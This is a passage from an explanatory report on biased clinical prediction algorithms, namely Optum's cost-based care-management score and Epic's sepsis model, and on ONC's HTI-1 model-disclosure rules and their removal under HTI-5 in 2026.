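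One health system's experience supports that advice. Partners HealthCare in Boston mapped its high-scoring patients and found that many lived in wealthy neighbourhoods, according to a trade-press report, *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019). It added information on chronic conditions, missed appointments and emergency visits, and left the final choice to doctors. About 15% of its candidates qualified on the score alone. In 2019 it replaced Optum's algorithm with a tool based on chronic conditions. Christine Vogeli, who described these changes, also co-wrote the 2019 study.

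But a doctor's review is a weak safeguard on its own. In the study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same groups would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the disparity, although administrative rules also affected enrolment.

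The bias came from using predicted cost as a measure of need, and both the hospitals and the algorithm's developer contributed to it. Brian Powers, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, told HMP Global Learning Network that a cost predictor will disadvantage Black patients if it is used to allocate help according to need. Hospitals chose to use the algorithm that way, but Obermeyer and colleagues also reported that its stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Cost was the industry's usual target, too. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

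### How well the finding has held up

The manufacturer's national test is the best answer to the objection that the evidence came from a single hospital, although the company used its own data and included only commercially insured patients. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019), a separate analysis of national survey data from 2015 and 2016, also found that Black people were typically much sicker than White people at the same level of risk. The survey could not test Optum's product, but it shows that the underlying pattern is not limited to one hospital.

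Most later re-analyses are less independent because they use a synthetic dataset that the researchers released to imitate the confidential patient records. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used it to compare two simple regression models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. Training on health substantially reduced the racial gap, with an estimated difference of 0.47 chronic conditions between the models. This confirms that the choice of outcome matters in the released data, but it adds no evidence about other patients.

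A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. It gives mild and severe conditions the same weight and misses undiagnosed illness, which may be more common among people with poor access to care. It also doesn't show who would benefit from a nurse's help. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) calls the measure imperfect but keeps it for comparison with the original study. It found that the errors in using cost to measure illness differed between enrolled patients and others, perhaps because the programme itself leads to more care and higher bills. A model trained on those bills could then treat costs caused by past help as a sign that a patient needs more.

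*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reports that hospitals that can only train a model to predict costs can still improve it by removing some inputs. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care. In the paper, leaving out past costs and demographic details and keeping only current health could make the model both fairer and more accurate at finding patients with high needs.

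Hospitals may also be able to detect the problem without a large study. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. It detected the bias in the cost label and indicated that chronic conditions were a better label. A hospital would still need data on both race and health to use the method.

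### Are cost-based scores still in use?

In evidence to the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) wrote that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that many developers sold cost predictors as measures of risk or need. The hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), records that Obermeyer had worked without pay to help the manufacturer rebuild its algorithm, but did not know whether it was selling the new version or the old one.

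The number of patients affected is uncertain. The 2019 paper gives an industry estimate that tools of this kind assess about 200 million people in the United States each year, while Obermeyer told the senators it was about 150 million. Ron Wyden, the committee's chairman, suggested that 100 million were still facing discrimination. Obermeyer replied that such algorithms were still in use, but did not endorse that number.

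Cost predictions are also legitimately used to set payments to insurers, where a similar problem can arise. Medicare adjusts its payments to private health plans using a formula fitted to past spending, so low spending on a group can lead to low payments for its members. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) tests two ways of changing the formula to meet fairer spending targets for minority groups.

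Some public programmes now predict outcomes other than cost. Hilltop (2026) describes one of Maryland's risk models, which predicts hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. California has gone further for Medi-Cal, its public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document Summary* (2025) criticises existing tools for their "narrow focus on cost or utilization". The state's own algorithm predicts events such as hospital admissions, as well as failure to receive needed care. A cost model would predict low costs for a person with no medical or pharmacy claims, but California treats a predicted absence of claims as a possible sign of unmet need.

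Among adults, the algorithm's high-risk group includes about 23% of those who later have one of the predicted outcomes, and more than half of the group have one. The state caps the group at about 10% of members because health plans can assess only a limited number of people. As of August 2026, the state had not decided whether to formally adopt the algorithm, according to the California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026).

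## Would disclosure have prevented these failures?

Disclosure alone would probably not have prevented either failure. Epic already gave hospitals much of the information about its sepsis model that HTI-1 later required, and Optum acknowledged that its care-management score predicted costs. Researchers found both faults by testing the algorithms on patients' records, which HTI-1 did not require hospitals to do. ONC has since repealed the disclosure requirements, partly because it had seen no evidence that they helped.

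### The sepsis model

HTI-1 would have covered the Epic Sepsis Model, because Epic supplies it with certified health record software and trained it on past patients' records. If the rule had applied when Epic released the model, Epic would have had to supply 31 source attributes, though it could have marked 11 of them "not available".

Hospitals already had part of this information. Epic issues a "model brief" for each of its predictive models, a document similar to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Lu, Callahan and colleagues examined the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models, including the sepsis model. ONC cited the preprint of this paper. The researchers collected the briefs in March 2021, three months before the Michigan study came out, and checked them against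 220 items from 15 reporting guidelines.

All 12 briefs described the training data, explained how clinicians should use the model and gave an AUC. But the median brief contained only 39% of the items that applied to it, and the most complete contained 47%. No brief gave a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty for its performance figures. Two-thirds gave a PPV, which a hospital needs to estimate false alarms, and 42% gave a sensitivity, which it needs to estimate missed cases. Fewer than one in ten included warnings about when to stop using the model.

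The 39% median is harsh because the guidelines together include 28 different performance statistics, many nearly redundant. Without those statistics, the median rises to 43%. Lu and colleagues described the combined list as a substantial reporting burden. HTI-1's list was about a seventh as long and would have filled some of the gaps they found, especially on fairness and monitoring.

Disclosure might not have revealed the problem with the sepsis model. The model was much less accurate at Michigan than Epic's documents indicated, but before the Michigan study, a developer in Epic's position could have marked the field for results in outside data as unavailable. A careful buyer might have taken the missing results as a reason to test the model.

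The timing problem would have been even easier to miss. Kamran and colleagues showed that the model's AUC depends heavily on whether researchers include scores from after clinicians suspected sepsis, and HTI-1 did not specify which scores a developer should count. It also did not require Epic to list antibiotic orders among the model's inputs, since the items on inputs concerned race, sex and similar patient characteristics.

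HTI-1 might have been more useful once the bad results were public. When its duties began in January 2025, many organisations were still using version 1. Several outside tests of that version existed by then, so Epic arguably had to include such results in the model's source attributes. Staff at a small hospital may never read a journal study of their software, but a poor result would be more likely to reach them if the software itself displayed it.

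### The care-management score

HTI-1 would probably not have covered the Optum score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Developers had to provide source attributes for predictive tools supplied as part of certified health IT, according to the law firm Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026). The Optum score used insurance claims, which a health system can analyse without its record software. If a hospital bought the score separately and displayed it in patients' charts, neither Optum nor the hospital had to fill in the source attributes.

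ONC's broader 2023 proposal might have covered a score displayed that way. When ONC narrowed the rule, it probably excluded the algorithm it had used as its main example of bias.

If the rule had applied, the source attributes would have included the tool's output, predicted cost, and its intended use, finding patients with complex health needs. A reader who compared the two could have asked whether cost was a good measure of need. But Optum did not hide that the model predicted cost, and predicting cost was normal in the industry, so many buyers could have read "predicted cost" without seeing a problem.

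To find the problem, a hospital had to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. HTI-1 called for developers to report a measure of fairness in test data but let them choose the measure. Optum could have truthfully reported that predicted costs matched actual costs about equally well in both groups and that the model did not use race.

Some hospitals seem to find it reassuring when race is left out of the data. In August 2022, California's attorney general began investigating how hospitals address racial bias in commercial algorithms. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking how this affected bias. Many also relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and said that vendors kept important details secret. This is better evidence that buyers lack information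 than either of the two well-known studies, although the department doesn't say how many hospitals these findings apply to.

The table compares the main faults with the source attributes closest to them.

| Fault | Closest source attribute | Truthful entry that could have left the fault hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model: much lower accuracy at Michigan than in Epic's documents | Validity in outside data | "Not available" |
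| Sepsis model: little useful warning before clinicians acted | Validity in test data | An AUC based on scores from the whole stay |
| Sepsis model: antibiotic orders used as an input | None | No entry required |
| Care-management score: cost used as a measure of need | Value the tool produces | None, since "predicted cost" reveals the choice |
| Care-management score: Black patients sicker at the same score | Fairness in test data | "Predicted costs match actual costs in both groups" |

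HTI-1's risk management duties might have done more than the source attributes, because they did not depend on a buyer noticing the problem. Optum's later national analysis showed that it had the data to find the racial gap. A duty to look for such problems could have prompted that analysis earlier, if the company had thought to compare health as well as cost. But the developer still chose the tests, and ONC set no minimum standard for the results.

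### Do hospitals check the models they use?

Hospitals commonly use predictive models for the same purposes as the two algorithms. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their record software, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Most of them used it to predict risks for inpatients, as sepsis models do, and to identify high-risk outpatients.

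Many hospitals do not test their predictive models themselves. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national hospital survey from before HTI-1's requirements took effect. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on how to evaluate medical AI, reports their finding that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated accuracy on local data and 44% evaluated bias. Well-resourced health systems ran these checks more often than rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas.

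These figures can support either side of the argument about disclosure. A hospital that cannot test a model itself needs the developer's results more, but it may also lack staff who can interpret them. Local testing would be a more reliable safeguard, particularly for sepsis models, whose accuracy varies widely between hospitals.

There is less evidence on whether anyone read the source attributes. In its proposal to remove them, ASTP/ONC (2025) wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also had none that the requirements had led a hospital to drop a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

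The lack of a demonstrated benefit is weak evidence that the source attributes were useless. They had been available for less than a year, and HTI-1 did not require hospitals to report whether staff used them. A purchasing committee that rejected a model after reading its source attributes would have had little reason to announce it. ONC nevertheless concluded that its earlier assumption about the attributes' value "was incorrect", though its evidence supported only the conclusion that nobody had shown a benefit.

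The evidence on the other side is mostly about demand for transparency. The California Department of Justice cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. These figures show that many organisations say they want the information, but not that it changes which models hospitals buy or how clinicians use them.

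### Why ONC proposed to remove the requirements

ONC published the HTI-5 proposal on 29 December 2025. It would remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software and revise seven, including the one on decision support.

A change of government was part of the reason. In HTI-1, ONC had cited two executive orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on safe AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025. A new order directed agencies to review actions taken under the safe AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy on American leadership in AI. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before the safe AI order, but said that many of its assumptions and objectives aligned with that order's goals.

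ONC also gave practical reasons. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information during care. The claim came from an April 2025 letter by the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to comply. That may well be true of a nurse responding to an alert, but in HTI-1's impact analysis, much of the expected benefit came from hospitals choosing better models, which they do before any alert appears.

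ONC wrote that the savings it had forecast were "not being realized". The proposal mentions savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better detection of sepsis. This was a high estimate based on assumptions, so ONC had no measured benefit either when it introduced the requirements or when it proposed to remove them.

ONC's third practical reason was unequal treatment. The EHR Association called it "simply unacceptable" that certified developers had to meet these requirements while many other technology companies did not. ONC accepted that it lacked the power to treat similar products alike. For example, the vendor of the care-management score could sell it to hospitals without providing any source attributes. But HTI-5 deals with the inequality by removing the requirements for certified developers, which gives buyers no more information about the other products.

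Finally, ONC argued that the requirements were slowing innovation. It relied on developers' reports for this too.

The proposal's section on decision support mentions neither Obermeyer and colleagues' study nor the 2021 study of the sepsis model. ONC argued that the requirements were costly and had not been shown to help, but it did not dispute that flawed algorithms had reached hospitals.

### The comments

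A large majority of public comments opposed removing the model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay on the final rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters answered the point about busy clinicians by saying that the cards' main readers were the staff who buy and oversee software. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association supported ONC's aim of removing duplicate criteria but disagreed with removing the model cards.

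The letter from California's attorney general describes the 2019 study's findings in detail and lists the Michigan sepsis study in a footnote. Neither study is much evidence that disclosure prevents harm, for the reasons above. California argued more persuasively that if hospitals found the model cards hard to use, ONC should have revised them. ONC could, for example, have specified how developers should measure accuracy and fairness.

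California also argued, citing court decisions, that an executive order does not by itself justify a change in regulation. It said removal would also shift work to hospitals, which have their own legal duties to avoid discrimination. One of its examples of a possible breach of state law closely resembles the care-management case. In that example, a system makes predictions from past claims, and patients who previously had poor access to care are denied services as a result.

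### What the final rule removes

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, revised seven and left 39 intact. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that ONC kept the privacy and security criteria after most commenters opposed their removal. Small and rural providers were especially worried that they lacked the bargaining power to get those features through contracts. The same concern applies to information about predictive models, but ONC still removed the requirement to provide it.

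Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the provisions that ONC removed:

- **Source attributes, § 170.315(b)(11)(iv) and (v):** the duty to provide the information, give users access to it and let them change it.
- **Risk management, § 170.315(b)(11)(vi):** the duty to analyse, mitigate and govern the risks of predictive tools.
- **Continuing review, § 170.402(b)(4):** the duty to keep source attributes and risk management practices up to date.

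The first of these paragraphs also contained the shorter list of facts to disclose about alerts based on clinical guidelines. That list included the four facts that software had to show before HTI-1, such as who developed and funded an alert. Certification will therefore require less disclosure about decision support than it did before HTI-1.

Most of the rule, including the changes to decision support, takes effect on 28 December 2026. Three of its amending instructions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. Developers may still provide source attributes voluntarily, and hospitals may ask for them in contracts.

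The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year from 2027. This estimate covers every change to certification, so it cannot be compared with the benefits ONC once expected from disclosure alone.

ONC's reasons in the final rule were similar to those in the proposal. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. None of these reasons contradicts the findings on sepsis or racial bias.

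The last reason holds only if other regulators cover the same ground, and they do so only in part. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs. But the care-management score did not use race, so a hospital that searched only for tools with race as an input would have missed it.
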